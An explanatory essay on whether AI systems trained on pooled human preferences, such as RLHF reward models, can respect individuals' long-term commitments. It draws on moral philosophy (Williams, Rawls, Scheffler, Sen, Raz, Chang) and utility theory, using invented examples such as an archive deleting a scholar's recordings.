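# Can an AI that learns from many people's pooled preferences respect each person's own long-term commitments?

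## What is learned from pooled preferences, and what is a personal commitment?

Value learning means inferring what people want or value from data about them, so that an AI system can act on it. The data can be people's choices, their stated opinions, or their judgements of what a system produces. Developers often combine data from many people into one target, which then shapes how the system treats everyone. But people also have commitments of their own, such as a life's work, a faith or the care of a relative, which give them reasons that others do not share. A system that follows the combined target may not be able to respect these commitments.

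The difficulty is partly technical and partly moral. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) divides the wider problem of aligning AI with human values in the same way. Engineers have to work out how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them, and someone has to decide which values to encode. He doubts that the two tasks are independent, because engineers' methods may limit the kinds of values they can encode.

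### Training on human ratings

For language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, the best-known method of value learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model on examples of good answers until it responds to questions instead of just continuing the text. Second, they show human raters pairs of answers, ask them to pick the better one, and use these comparisons to train a reward model, a learned function that takes in a text and returns a single number for how good it is. Third, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

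The method suits tasks where nobody can write down what makes an answer good. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither is the correct one, but people can still say which they like better.

In the standard version of the second step, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their two scores, r(A) and r(B):

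P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = r(A) − r(B)

When two answers have equal scores, each has a one-half probability of being preferred. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to take extra paid work at weekends, and 80 of 100 raters prefer the answer that recommends the work. If developers had only this comparison, the best-fitting gap between the two scores would be the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4 points in favour of the work. That gap reflects how the raters split, but not who the other twenty were, or whether they disliked the wording or believed that one day of the weekend belongs to God.

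The formula has a single r, with no index for the rater, so everyone's comparisons go into one model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this treats raters as interchangeable and any disagreement between them as noise around a shared judgement. The assumption does little harm where people mostly agree. Where they really disagree about what a system should do, fitting the reward model settles the disagreement, and under idealised conditions it follows a known voting rule. Lambert, who has trained such models, lists whether developers should treat disagreement among raters as noise or as a signal as an open question.

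RLHF is now only one part of a language model's training after its initial training on text. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use programs to check answers and reward the correct ones. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, which are still pooled. AI systems also make some of the judgements that raters once made, though Lambert writes that outsiders do not know what share they make for the latest models. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. People outside the companies therefore have difficulty telling whose preferences a given system has learned.

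### Preference, utility and aggregation

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a comparative evaluation that belongs to somebody, so "Ana prefers tea to coffee" is a statement about Ana and could be true even if coffee were the better drink. People state their preferences, show them in their choices, or leave others to infer them. In everyday use, "prefer" can refer to what someone would enjoy more or to what they favour after taking everything into account. A man may prefer the cinema to visiting his mother in hospital in the first sense, but prefer the visit in the second. A rater who chooses one of two answers could be reporting either kind of preference.

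People also don't always have a preference between two options. The same entry mentions a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the death of one particular friend or of two particular acquaintances. A rating form may require an answer anyway. Lambert reports that some early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie, and then reduced each rating to a choice of one answer over the other before training the reward model.

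A utility function assigns numbers to one person's preferences over outcomes, including risky ones. If Ana ranks tea first, coffee second and water last, we can set tea at 1 and water at 0. Coffee gets 0.5 if she finds a guaranteed cup of it exactly as good as a coin toss between tea and water. If the gamble would need a 90 per cent chance of tea to be as good to her as the coffee, coffee gets 0.9. The numbers represent her ranking and the risks she would take, not how much pleasure she gets. Economists once used "utility" to mean pleasure, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they later made preference the basic notion and constructed utility from it. Anything a person ranks can therefore enter her utility function, including keeping a promise.

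Aggregation combines many people's preferences into one ranking, score or decision. Five friends aggregate their preferences when they vote on where to eat, and developers aggregate preferences when they fit a reward model to thousands of comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the field that studies such procedures, whose inputs may be votes, preferences, judgements or levels of welfare. The choice of procedure can change the result. If three of the friends slightly favour pizza and the other two cannot eat it, a show of hands selects pizza, but a procedure that weighed how much each friend stood to lose might well select something else.

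### Commitments and the reasons they give

A commitment is a lasting attachment to a project, person, faith or principle that someone does not reconsider whenever something better is on offer. Three invented people each have one. Mira compiles a dictionary of a language with few speakers left, Tomas keeps a weekly day of rest, and Lena cares for her brother at home.

Philosophers also use "commitment" in other senses. Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, distinguishes "rational" commitment, as when believing one thing commits a person to believing what follows from it, from "moral" commitment, for which the model is a promise to somebody. He uses "internal commitment" for dedication to something, such as a career or a relationship, which is the sense that fits Mira, Tomas and Lena. Lena may also have promised her parents that she would look after her brother, but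 her dedication to him does not depend on that promise.

Schaab discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that people who commit themselves give themselves a new reason by an act of will. He thinks her account needs repair, because if a reason depends wholly on a person's will, it seems that the person cannot fail to live up to it. One can use the notion of commitment without settling this dispute.

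A commitment withstands new reasons better than a desire or even a firm plan does. Alonso (2024), in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, starts from a person who wants to see a film tonight. She can still want to see it while deciding to stay in with a novel. If she intends to see it, she has settled the question and will normally leave it settled unless a relevant new reason turns up. A committed person tends to hold on even when some such reasons do turn up, and Alonso explains this extra firmness by the person's endorsement of a norm in addition to her intention. For example, Tomas is committed to a day of rest and declines a well-paid shift that day, even though the money is a good reason to work. He might go to work if a hospital were short of staff after an accident, but he could still be committed, because Alonso claims only that commitments tend to withstand some contrary reasons.

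Tomas's refusal of the shift is also a preference, for the free day over the money. A colleague who turns down the same shift to watch a football match has that preference too, and a form that recorded only their choices would show no difference between them. If the match moved to another day, the colleague would take the shift and Tomas would not. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) offers a general account of such cases, in which people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons. On this account, preferences carry information about those sources and can stand in for them, but they are not what AI systems should ultimately aim at.

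An agent-neutral reason is one that anyone has, such as a reason to reduce suffering, while an agent-relative reason refers back to the person who has it, such as a reason to care for one's own brother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a phone call that would make a friend happy. If all that matters is that the call would make somebody happy, the reason is agent-neutral, and the caller has an equal reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy it equally. If it matters that the person is the caller's friend, the reason is agent-relative. Philosophers distinguish the two in several ways that do not quite agree. The entry quotes a convenient test from Philip Pettit, by which a reason is agent-relative if nobody can state it in full without a pronoun referring back to the person who has it, as in "he promised to do it" or "it would benefit his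 children".

Such reasons need not be selfish, since Lena may have to give up a good deal to look after her brother. They can also be common, because everyone with a brother may have a reason of the same form, each concerning a different man. There can be reasons of both kinds for the same project. Anyone has some reason to want Mira's language on record, and that reason would be fully satisfied if a university team finished a dictionary without her, but her own reason to finish the work she has given her life to would not be satisfied at all.

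### Recorded, weighed, protected

Saying that an AI system "represents" a commitment can mean different things. The system may *record* the commitment, which means only that it has the information. It may *weigh* the commitment as one factor in its decision. Or it may *protect* the commitment by limiting when benefits to other people can justify overriding it.

Suppose a national archive uses an AI system to decide which digital collections to keep. Mira's dictionary depends on recordings of elderly speakers that exist only in one of these collections. She has explained this in a letter, which is in the system's files. But the recordings have almost no visitors, and the system ranks collections by visitor numbers without giving her commitment any weight.

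The archive's engineers now change the score so that it adds up everyone's gains and losses. On an invented scale, Mira would lose 1,000 points if the recordings were deleted, and each viewer would gain 0.01 if popular films replaced them. With 50,000 viewers, the gains total 500, so the system keeps the recordings. With 200,000 viewers, the gains total 2,000, so it deletes them. The score includes Mira's commitment in both cases, perhaps quite accurately, but the outcome depends on the size of an audience that has no connection with her.

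To protect Mira's commitment, the archive might adopt a rule against destroying the basis of a person's life's work for small gains to others, however many people benefit. Raising the number in her row would not be enough, because the preferences of a large enough audience can add up to more than any finite number. The rule could still allow exceptions for more serious needs, such as urgently storing medical records after a disaster.

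Gabriel describes rights in similar terms, as individuals' claims against collectives that resist aggregation, and he suspects that engineers will find it hard to guarantee respect for them in a system that learns by maximising a score. Mira's dictionary may or may not deserve protection this strong. One could argue that a life's work should count heavily but not absolutely, and that an archive that gave every devoted scholar a veto would soon be unable to delete anything. One could also argue that a little extra entertainment for strangers cannot make up for some losses, however many strangers benefit.

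### One user at a time, or one decision for everyone

The archive's system makes one decision for everybody, and Mira and the film viewers cannot both have the space. But an assistant that helps one user at a time can give Lena and Tomas different answers. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that alignment research has tended to focus on the instructions, intentions or preferences of a single human operator. It contrasts this with "social value alignment", which calls for principles that the people affected by a technology widely endorse.

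A chatbot trained by RLHF belongs partly to each setting, because it learns from many raters together but serves each user separately. Suppose Lena asks it whether to accept a job in another city. Most raters may have preferred answers that encourage people to take such chances. In many such conversations, the assistant could treat her care for her brother as fixed and help her plan around it without anyone else losing anything. If it doesn't, it probably either lacks the information or has picked up a habit of advice from people whose lives are unlike hers. The question for an assistant is therefore whether it can learn from many people's ratings and still help each user according to her own commitments, including those that most raters would not share.

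Better information would not remove the conflict at the archive. The same is true of larger decisions of this type, up to coherent extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI do what people would agree in wishing for if they knew more and had thought more. The question is whether any method of combining everyone's preferences into one decision can prevent many small gains from overriding what one person has built her life around, and when it should do so.

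## Why would a person's own project give reasons that a sum of everyone's preferences leaves out?

When the archive's system added up everyone's gains and losses, it counted Mira's dictionary at 1,000 points and deleted her recordings once the viewers' gains reached 2,000. The sum included her loss. The best-known argument that such a sum still leaves something out is the philosopher Bernard Williams's objection to utilitarianism, the view that people ought to do whatever produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone's equally. He made it in "A Critique of Utilitarianism", his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to see how moral theory can avoid alienating people from what they care about most.

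### George and the weapons laboratory

George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. His wife works to support the family, and the strain is harming the children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and says he cannot accept. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him and the post will go to a rival who is likely to pursue the research with much more zeal, which is partly why he wants George to take it.

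On a utilitarian view, George should take the job, because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams thinks this answer is wrong, and it also bothers him that a utilitarian would find it obvious. In his other example, a traveller, Jim, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it, but he denies that Jim could work this out just by comparing one death with twenty.

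In both cases, if the man refuses, somebody else will do something worse. In utilitarianism, an action's value depends on the state of the world that results, so George is as responsible for what his rival develops if he refuses as for what he would develop himself. Williams calls this "negative responsibility", and it leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do.

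Williams traces that thought to people's projects. He grants that happiness is worth promoting, but points out that people mostly become happy by being absorbed in something else. Some of their projects are ordinary wants, such as food for one's family, and others are what he calls commitments. People can be committed to another person, a political cause, a career, their own genius or even the pursuit of danger. A utilitarian should welcome commitments, because a good deal of human happiness depends on them. But she must also treat her own as one set of satisfactions among all those she could bring about, and drop them when something else would produce a greater total.

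That total depends on what other people happen to want. If George's rival had been lazy, refusing the post might have produced the higher total. Williams finds it absurd to expect a man to give up something he has built his life around because other people's projects have changed the total. It would make him a mere channel that takes in everyone's projects and puts out the best overall decision. For many projects, Williams accepts "we have already counted that" as a perfectly reasonable answer. For example, Mira could hardly complain if she had to give up her usual seat in the reading room to someone who needed it more. But he denies that the same answer is enough for a commitment.

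In a later essay, "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), Williams uses the term "ground project" for a project that makes a person's life meaningful and gives her a reason to go on living. He thinks that for most people a cluster of projects does this rather than a single one. A ground project need not be selfish, so Lena's care for her brother could be one. Williams argues that when the impartial good requires someone to give up what makes her want to go on living, it can be unreasonable for her to do so.

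Williams argues that a utilitarian can't solve this problem simply by including more of George's misery in the sum. If taking the job is best before anyone counts George's feelings about it, she must regard his guilt as resting on a mistake, so she has little reason to give it much weight. If she counts it anyway because it is real suffering, she must also count discomfort that comes from prejudice. Williams imagines a society in which most people are so prejudiced that they can't bear the sight of a small, harmless racial minority. The discomfort of enough prejudiced people could then justify removing the minority. If she avoids this by ignoring feelings that rest on non-utilitarian views, she has to ignore George's as well. She could try to discount only hostile feelings, but she would then need a way to judge which feelings deserve to count, and adding them up doesn't provide one.

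In any case, George is not predicting that he would feel bad. He thinks that the work is wrong.

### What exactly is the objection?

Philosophers disagree about what Williams was objecting to. Some think he objected that utilitarianism makes people give up too much by cutting them off from their deepest desires and attachments. *The Meaning of Integrity* (Marshall, 2025) attributes this reading to Samuel Scheffler. Elizabeth Ashford reads Williams in a similar way, according to *Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem* (Venkatesh, 2024). Ashford replies that any plausible morality will sometimes require people to set their commitments aside in an emergency, and that emergencies are common in a world with so much extreme poverty.

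Marshall thinks the objection concerns people's ethical judgements, not their desires in general. He gives the example of a diner choosing between pork schnitzel and spaghetti carbonara, which also contains pork. If she only wants a nice meal, she can swap one dish for the other and lose nothing that matters. But if she is a vegetarian for the sake of the animals, she can't set that commitment aside just because both dishes look good. According to Marshall, a commitment need not outweigh everything else every time, but the person who holds it always sees it as a real reason. Utilitarianism requires her to start by assuming that it matters only as much as the total of everyone's preferences implies.

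Marshall's best evidence is another of Williams's examples, in which a man can save either his wife or a stranger. Saving his wife may well be right under an impartial theory, so he would not have to give up anything. Williams still thinks something has gone wrong if the man needs to know that the theory permits it before he acts, and the objection that such theories demand too much sacrifice cannot explain why. But Marshall's reading fits some of Williams's other examples less well, such as one's own genius or the pursuit of danger. Marshall thinks commitments concern something beyond oneself, and it is hard to see how these would qualify. Mira would have a commitment in his sense if she believed that the language ought to survive, but perhaps not if she mainly wanted to be the person who finished the dictionary.

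Venkatesh takes the objection to be about what people are psychologically able to do. Someone who accepts utilitarianism has to regard her projects impartially, giving them no extra value because they are hers. She also has to regard them as dispensable, treating outcomes in which she drops them as real options. A committed person can imagine such outcomes, and under extreme pressure she might even choose one. George could take the job because someone was holding a gun to his wife's head, and still have been committed to opposing chemical weapons. But when he deliberates in ordinary circumstances, taking it is not one of his options. If that is what commitment involves, nobody can accept utilitarianism and also be committed to a project of their own.

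The two readings call for different answers. If the trouble is what George loses, a theory could answer it by giving his projects more weight. If the trouble is how he has to think, more weight won't help, because he would still have to treat his opposition to the weapons as something a large enough gain could outweigh. The text better supports Marshall and Venkatesh's reading, because Williams expects utilitarians to say that abandoning a central project would be very disagreeable and so would lose a lot of utility, and he says this is not his point.

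### Separate lives and extra weight

John Rawls raised a different objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person can sensibly go to the dentist today to avoid worse pain next year, because she gets both the pain and the benefit. Rawls argues that utilitarianism extends this way of choosing to a whole society, as though everyone's desires belonged to one person. He concludes that utilitarians don't take seriously the fact that people are separate.

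In the archive example, no single viewer receives all of the 2,000 points that outweigh Mira's loss, because they are spread over 200,000 viewers. Rawls's charge concerns what anyone could say to Mira to justify that loss. It does not depend on how she thinks about her project, or on whether she has a commitment at all.

Utilitarians know that Mira and the viewers are different people, but they think that gains to some can justify losses to others. Most of their critics agree in some cases, such as closing a street for an ambulance. The separateness of persons suggests that a larger total is not always enough to justify a loss, but it doesn't establish what would be enough. Rawls concluded that a society's basic institutions should first secure equal liberties and fair opportunity, then give priority to its worst-off members. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), used the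 same idea to defend rights that nobody may violate for the sake of a greater overall good. These conclusions are very different, and each needs further argument.

Scheffler's proposal, in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), is more modest. He starts from the fact that people care about their own projects out of proportion to the importance of those projects in the overall total. Morality should leave room for this, he thinks, so he gives each person a "prerogative" to count her own losses for more than other people's gains. In a simplified form, she may keep to her project if

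G ≤ M × C

where C is what she would lose by giving it up, G is what others would gain if she did, and M is a number greater than 1. Scheffler does not say what M should be.

Suppose Mira owns the server that holds the recordings, and film lovers ask her to replace them with popular films. She would lose 1,000 points, and 200,000 viewers would gain 2,000 in total. A utilitarian would tell her to give up the space. If M is 3, she may keep the recordings, because 2,000 is less than 3 × 1,000. With more than 300,000 viewers, the total gain would exceed 3,000, and she would have to give up the space.

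The prerogative partly answers the complaint about how much people must give up. But as Marshall argues, it does not answer the complaint about how people have to think, since Mira would still have to monitor the size of the audience. It may also allow too much. Shelly Kagan objected in 1984 that such a permission would let people harm others for their own benefit. If Mira could save her dictionary only by wiping another scholar's files, and that scholar would lose 2,000 points, the same inequality would allow her to do it. To prevent this, Scheffler would need a separate restriction on harming people, but he concludes that nobody has found a good rationale for restrictions that forbid certain acts even when they would have the best results.

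### Could a utilitarian keep her commitments?

Peter Railton's "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984) argues that utilitarians and others who judge actions by their results can have commitments after all. In one of his examples, Juan lives apart from his wife, Linda, and usually sees her every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip. He would probably have done more good by giving the fare to a charity to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton thinks it may still be best for Juan to be the kind of husband who makes the trip, because people who love their families without calculating may do more good over a lifetime than people who are always ready to calculate. Juan does not visit Linda to improve the world, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible.

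On this view, the total is a standard for judging lives and actions, and people need not consult it whenever they act. Venkatesh adds that George's opposition to chemical weapons is likely to affect how he votes, which marches he joins and what he says to his friends for decades. If those actions do good, and taking the job would mean dropping the commitment behind them, then all of that good counts against the job in the total, as does the distress of losing part of his identity. Utilitarianism may therefore tell George to refuse in more situations than Williams's brief sketch suggests.

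Williams discusses an earlier version of Railton's idea. He doubts that anyone can be truly spontaneous while reassuring herself that her spontaneity is for the best. He also thinks that little of utilitarianism is left if it leaves completely open how people should think, so long as the results are good. I don't think this second point defeats Railton, because a standard can matter without people thinking about it all the time, and Juan's does matter if it would lead him to change his life. But under that standard, Juan may stay devoted to Linda only as long as devotion of that kind has good enough results, and the same condition would apply to Mira's commitment.

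The most direct reply is to accept that utilitarianism and commitment are incompatible and give up commitment. Venkatesh (2022), in *Against commitment*, starts from how much people's projects depend on others. Mira could not work on her dictionary without the speakers who recorded their words, the people who made her equipment and grew her food, and a society in which compiling dictionaries is a recognised activity. The work would also mean less to her if nobody would ever use it.

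Venkatesh combines this dependence with three principles that many non-utilitarians accept:

- People who can save others in their immediate vicinity from serious and urgent danger ought to consider doing so. He argues that trade and modern communications have brought people on the other side of the world into our vicinity in the sense that matters.
- Anyone who makes use of other people's abilities, activities or bodies for a project should sometimes be prepared to give it up for their sake. Otherwise she is treating them as tools.
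- People who contribute to an unjust system share a responsibility to change it. He takes this from the philosopher Iris Marion Young, whose main example is the clothing industry. Someone who loves fashion and works to reform the industry is working towards a world in which her hobby might no longer exist.

Each principle requires people to be open to giving up a project. If that is enough to rule out commitment, then utilitarianism is not the only view that rules it out, and anyone who accepts one of the three principles cannot use Williams's objection against utilitarianism. Venkatesh also thinks that a person who refuses to consider giving up her project cuts herself off from others, including the people who made the project possible, because she keeps them out of her thoughts.

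This is a strong argument against commitment as Venkatesh defines it, but he says he isn't attacking everything people ordinarily call commitment. Mira could accept all three principles and still let only some claims override her project. She might be willing to stop work to save someone's life, or to withdraw the recordings if publishing them would seriously harm the speakers. None of the principles requires her to give up the dictionary because 200,000 strangers would each slightly prefer a film.

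Venkatesh considers a similar definition, on which a committed person refuses to drop her project for utilitarian reasons but might drop it for others. He objects that Williams's argument would then amount to the more general claim that utilitarianism picks out the wrong moral reasons. He may be right, but we would still need to answer the question that matters at the archive, which is what kinds of gain to other people can justify Mira's loss.

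### When a system chooses for many people

Read strictly, Williams's integrity objection does not apply to the deletion, because it concerns George's relation to his own actions. Here the archive's system does the deleting, and it has no life's work to betray. Mira may lose the work of a lifetime, but nobody has asked her to act against her convictions or to regard that work as dispensable. She remains free to believe that the dictionary matters, to protest and to look for other copies.

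It does apply when a system needs a person to carry out the option with the highest total. Suppose an AI system that allocated jobs told George to report to the weapons laboratory because his reluctance would slow the research, or an assistant told Lena to move to another city because her work there would benefit more people than caring for her brother at home. Lena would then be in George's position, because she would have to treat her brother's needs as one claim among many or refuse the advice.

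Mira may favour her own project even when strangers would gain more from something else. People can easily accept this without accepting that everyone else has a duty to leave alone what her project depends on. If Mira and another scholar apply for the last grant in their field, each may try to win it, even though the loser's life's work will suffer. Scheffler's theory includes the permission but not the duty. It allows Mira to keep films off her own server, but it doesn't protect the archive's recordings from deletion by its director. If deleting them would produce the better total and require no sacrifice from him, the theory requires him to do it.

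Mira's reason, that this is her dictionary, is agent-relative, so the archive cannot share it. The archive can have the agent-neutral reason that it is good for people to finish what they have built their lives around. But that reason can go into the sum with everything else, where the films may outweigh it.

Protection therefore needs a further argument. Rawls's charge looks more useful than Williams's objection because it applies to anyone who decides how to distribute gains and losses between separate people. One way to develop it is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, under which a decision must rest on principles that no one could reasonably reject. If the archive had promised to keep whatever people deposited there, that promise would provide a simpler argument. In favor of summing preferences, John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions about rational choice, a collective ranking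 has to be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

In the last part of his critique, Williams denies that a government is being neutral when it adds up its citizens' wants. He is responding to a common argument that a secular state should take those wants as it finds them and commit itself to as little else as possible, which seems to favour adding them up. He imagines a landowner who is about to lose his avenue of lime trees to a motorway and asks for one penny in compensation, because nothing could compensate him. A planner who records either a penny or an enormous cost has misunderstood the landowner, who isn't naming a price. Williams adds that governments never just follow preferences, since what people want depends partly on what they think is possible, and governments influence that.

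Even if Williams is right that the sum misdescribes the landowner, it does not follow that the landowner should keep his trees. The motorway might save many lives, and Williams offers no formula for deciding. But his example is a reason to doubt a planner who thinks the only remaining problem is to find the right number.

Railton's reply also applies less well when a system makes the choice. Juan has a reason not to calculate, because a husband who was always calculating would probably be a worse husband and might do less good. That reason doesn't apply to the archive's software, which can recompute the total every night without harming a marriage. A utilitarian could still argue that the archive should follow a fixed rule. Few people would spend thirty years on a dictionary if they knew that its sources could be deleted whenever a large enough audience wanted the space. A rule against such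 deletions might therefore do more good than deciding each case separately, but this argument protects Mira's recordings only as long as the rule does more good.

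## Can one person's choices and ratings show that she has a commitment?

The 1,000 points for Mira's loss in the archive example were invented. A real archive would have to estimate the figure, most likely from her past choices or her answers when asked to compare options. If such data can't distinguish a commitment from a strong liking, the problem arises before anyone pools her preferences with other people's.

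### What a choice leaves out

The economist Amartya Sen raised this problem for his own discipline in *Rational Fools* (1977), which contrasts two ways concern for others can affect what someone does. If hearing about torture makes a person feel ill, she has what Sen calls sympathy, and she will feel better if the torture stops. If hearing about it doesn't make her worse off, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something about it, she has a commitment. In the clearest cases, a person acting from commitment picks an option she expects to leave her worse off than another she could have had.

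He illustrates this with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains, but when asked, he says he would have taken the small one. The second boy points out that he has got it. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because the other boy's pleasure pleased him, he has lost nothing. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment. But he would have picked the same apple for either reason, so a record of his choice would not show his motive.

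Philosophers and economists still argue about the apple example. Geoffrey Brennan doubts that it shows what commitment is. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, concludes that sympathy and commitment differ in a person's reason for acting, not in how much welfare she expects. In separate work on the example, Peacock sees a connection between commitment and agent-relative reasons that Sen never made explicit.

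Mira's work on the dictionary may well be what makes her happiest. Sen suggests that a choice that is best for the chooser can still express a commitment, if she would have made it in at least one situation where it was not best for her. Whether Mira has a commitment therefore depends partly on what she would have chosen in situations she has never faced. Sen adds that this is hard to establish, even in one's own case, because people don't always know what they would have done.

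Many economists avoided the question by defining whatever a person chose as what she preferred. A saint and a miser then both maximise their own utility, as long as their choices are consistent. Sen objects that economists expect a single ranking to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her view of what she ought to do and her actual behaviour. He proposes adding rankings of preference rankings, so that a smoker can prefer to smoke but also prefer not to have that preference.

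In AI research, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection, pointing out that when someone puts her career before her relationships, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Researchers can try to leave out choices made under pressure or addiction, but they then need a view about which influences distort a choice, and they can't get that view from the choices themselves.

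### Reasons for ignoring other reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described another feature of commitments that choices can hide. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he imagines Colin, who has promised his wife that he will consider only their son's interests when deciding about the boy's education. Colin would like to leave his job and write a book, which he couldn't afford if he had to pay school fees. This is a good reason against a private school, and the promise doesn't weaken it, but the promise gives Colin a reason not to act on it. Raz calls this an exclusionary reason. He used the idea to explain the authority of law, but Heuer notes in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (2023) that he thought such reasons were common outside the law too.

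Tomas seems not to let money count on his day of rest. When he turns down a well-paid shift that day, he need not think the day is worth more than the money. He can still respond to a hospital emergency, because his commitment doesn't require him to ignore it.

Suppose an engineer represents Tomas with a single reward score that gives 10 points for keeping his day of rest and one point for each unit of convenience, including what the money would buy. If working brings 10 units of convenience, working and resting are tied. If it brings 11, working scores higher. The engineer could give the day of rest 1,000 points instead, but working would still score higher if it brought 1,001 units.

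Someone who varied the offers could tell the two patterns apart. Suppose a colleague needs help on the day of rest, which is worth 4 points, and the shift brings 5 units of convenience. The engineer's score favours resting, by 10 to 9. If the convenience rises to 7 units, the score favours working, by 11 to 10. If Tomas excludes convenience, only the colleague's 4 points count against resting, and he stays at home however convenient the shift is. But he would go if the colleague's need grew to 11 points. If convenience never changes his answer but need sometimes does, that is good evidence of an exclusionary reason. It isn't conclusive, because he might still accept a more convenient shift than anyone has offered him.

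An engineer who knew about the exclusion could build it into the score by giving convenience no points on days of rest. But the exclusion is hard to discover, because few people receive a series of offers designed to test what they ignore.

Daniel Whiting rejects Raz's second-order reasons because he thinks people cannot choose which reasons to act on. Noam Gur accepts that such reasons could exist but doubts that it is reasonable to exclude valid considerations completely. Raz's idea also fits some commitments better than others. Lena might think hard about a job in another city, talk it over with her brother and still turn it down, without having excluded any considerations.

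### Can a number give one thing absolute priority?

Another way to stop convenience from outweighing the day is to give the day lexical priority. The name comes from dictionary order, where every word that starts with A comes before every word that starts with B, whatever letters follow. If the day has lexical priority for Tomas, he ranks any option in which he keeps it above any option in which he doesn't. He compares convenience only between options that are the same in whether he keeps the day.

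People sometimes assume that a utility function can't express this. With finitely many options, it always can. An engineer can arrange Tomas's options from worst to best and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. It is even possible when convenience varies continuously and has no upper limit. For example, let

U = D + c / (1 + c)

where D is 1 if Tomas keeps the day and 0 if he doesn't, and c is the amount of convenience, which is never negative. The second term is always less than 1, so a million units of convenience can't make up for losing the day. The earlier score let convenience buy the day because it added units without limit, not because it used numbers.

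The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that the method fails when both things vary continuously. Suppose Tomas cares first about how long he rests, down to any fraction of a second, and uses convenience only to break ties. For each length of rest, a utility function would have to assign a higher number to one unit of convenience than to none, leaving a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different lengths could not overlap, because any longer rest would have to score above any shorter one. Every gap contains at least one fraction (a whole number divided by another), so there would have to be at least as many fractions as lengths of rest. But mathematicians can put all the fractions in a numbered list, and no such list can include every length in a continuous range, so no utility function can represent this ranking.

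A complete and consistent ranking has a real-valued utility function exactly when there is a list of options, possibly infinite, such that whenever one option ranks above another, some option on the list ranks between them or ties with one of them. Any ranking of finitely many options meets this condition, but Tomas's ranking, where rest and convenience vary continuously, does not.

Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so Debreu's case rarely matters in practice. Risk matters more. Suppose Tomas can take an early train home the evening before his day of rest, or a later one that gives him one unit of convenience. If the later train breaks down, he will have to travel on the day itself. Let p be the probability of that, and suppose he chooses by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. The formula above gives the early train 1 and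 the later train

1.5 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p = 1.5 − p

He should therefore take the later train whenever the risk of losing the day is below one half. No amount of convenience would justify giving up the day for certain, but a single unit would justify almost a 50 per cent risk of losing it. If the engineer multiplies D by 1,000, Tomas should accept a risk of up to 1 in 2,000. A larger multiplier would reduce the acceptable risk further, but no finite one would bring it to zero.

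Under strict lexical priority, Tomas would refuse even a one-in-a-billion risk of travelling on his day of rest for the sake of convenience. Few committed people live like that. He probably catches trains that might break down, and he would work in an emergency. A finite weight may therefore describe him better, if somebody can work out what it should be. A constraint might describe him better still. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentions both lexical ordering and constraints, which keep some values within a set range while a system maximises others. For example, an assistant planning Tomas's journeys could keep the risk of travelling on his day of rest below 1 per cent and then choose the most convenient train.

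### When neither option is better

Unlike Tomas in the examples so far, Mira might not have had a definite preference before she started her dictionary. Suppose she was choosing between compiling it and taking a teaching post, and neither seemed better. If the two had been equally good, a slightly higher salary would have made the teaching post better. But she could reasonably have found that neither seemed better even with the higher salary. In that case, the two were not equally good to begin with.

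The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the small improvement argument. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she concludes that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. One objection is that the chooser simply doesn't know which is better. Chang answers with a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie. A person who has tasted both would know if she enjoyed one more than the other. She may enjoy neither more, even after the pie is improved with whipped cream. Other philosophers, including John Broome, think that in such cases it is indeterminate which option is better. Chang disagrees because she thinks indeterminacy would always make it rational to choose arbitrarily, and people don't treat a choice of career that way.

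In Chang's view, when Mira's other reasons leave the options on a par, Mira can commit to the dictionary by putting her will behind it, which gives her a new reason to compile it. She may then have most reason to do so, though someone in the same position who had committed to teaching would have most reason to teach. Schaab's doubt about reasons that depend on the will applies here too. Commitments as Chang describes them are also less firm than Mira's now is, because Chang thinks a person can undo one in the next moment. But her account explains how two people with the same talents and opportunities could end up with different reasons.

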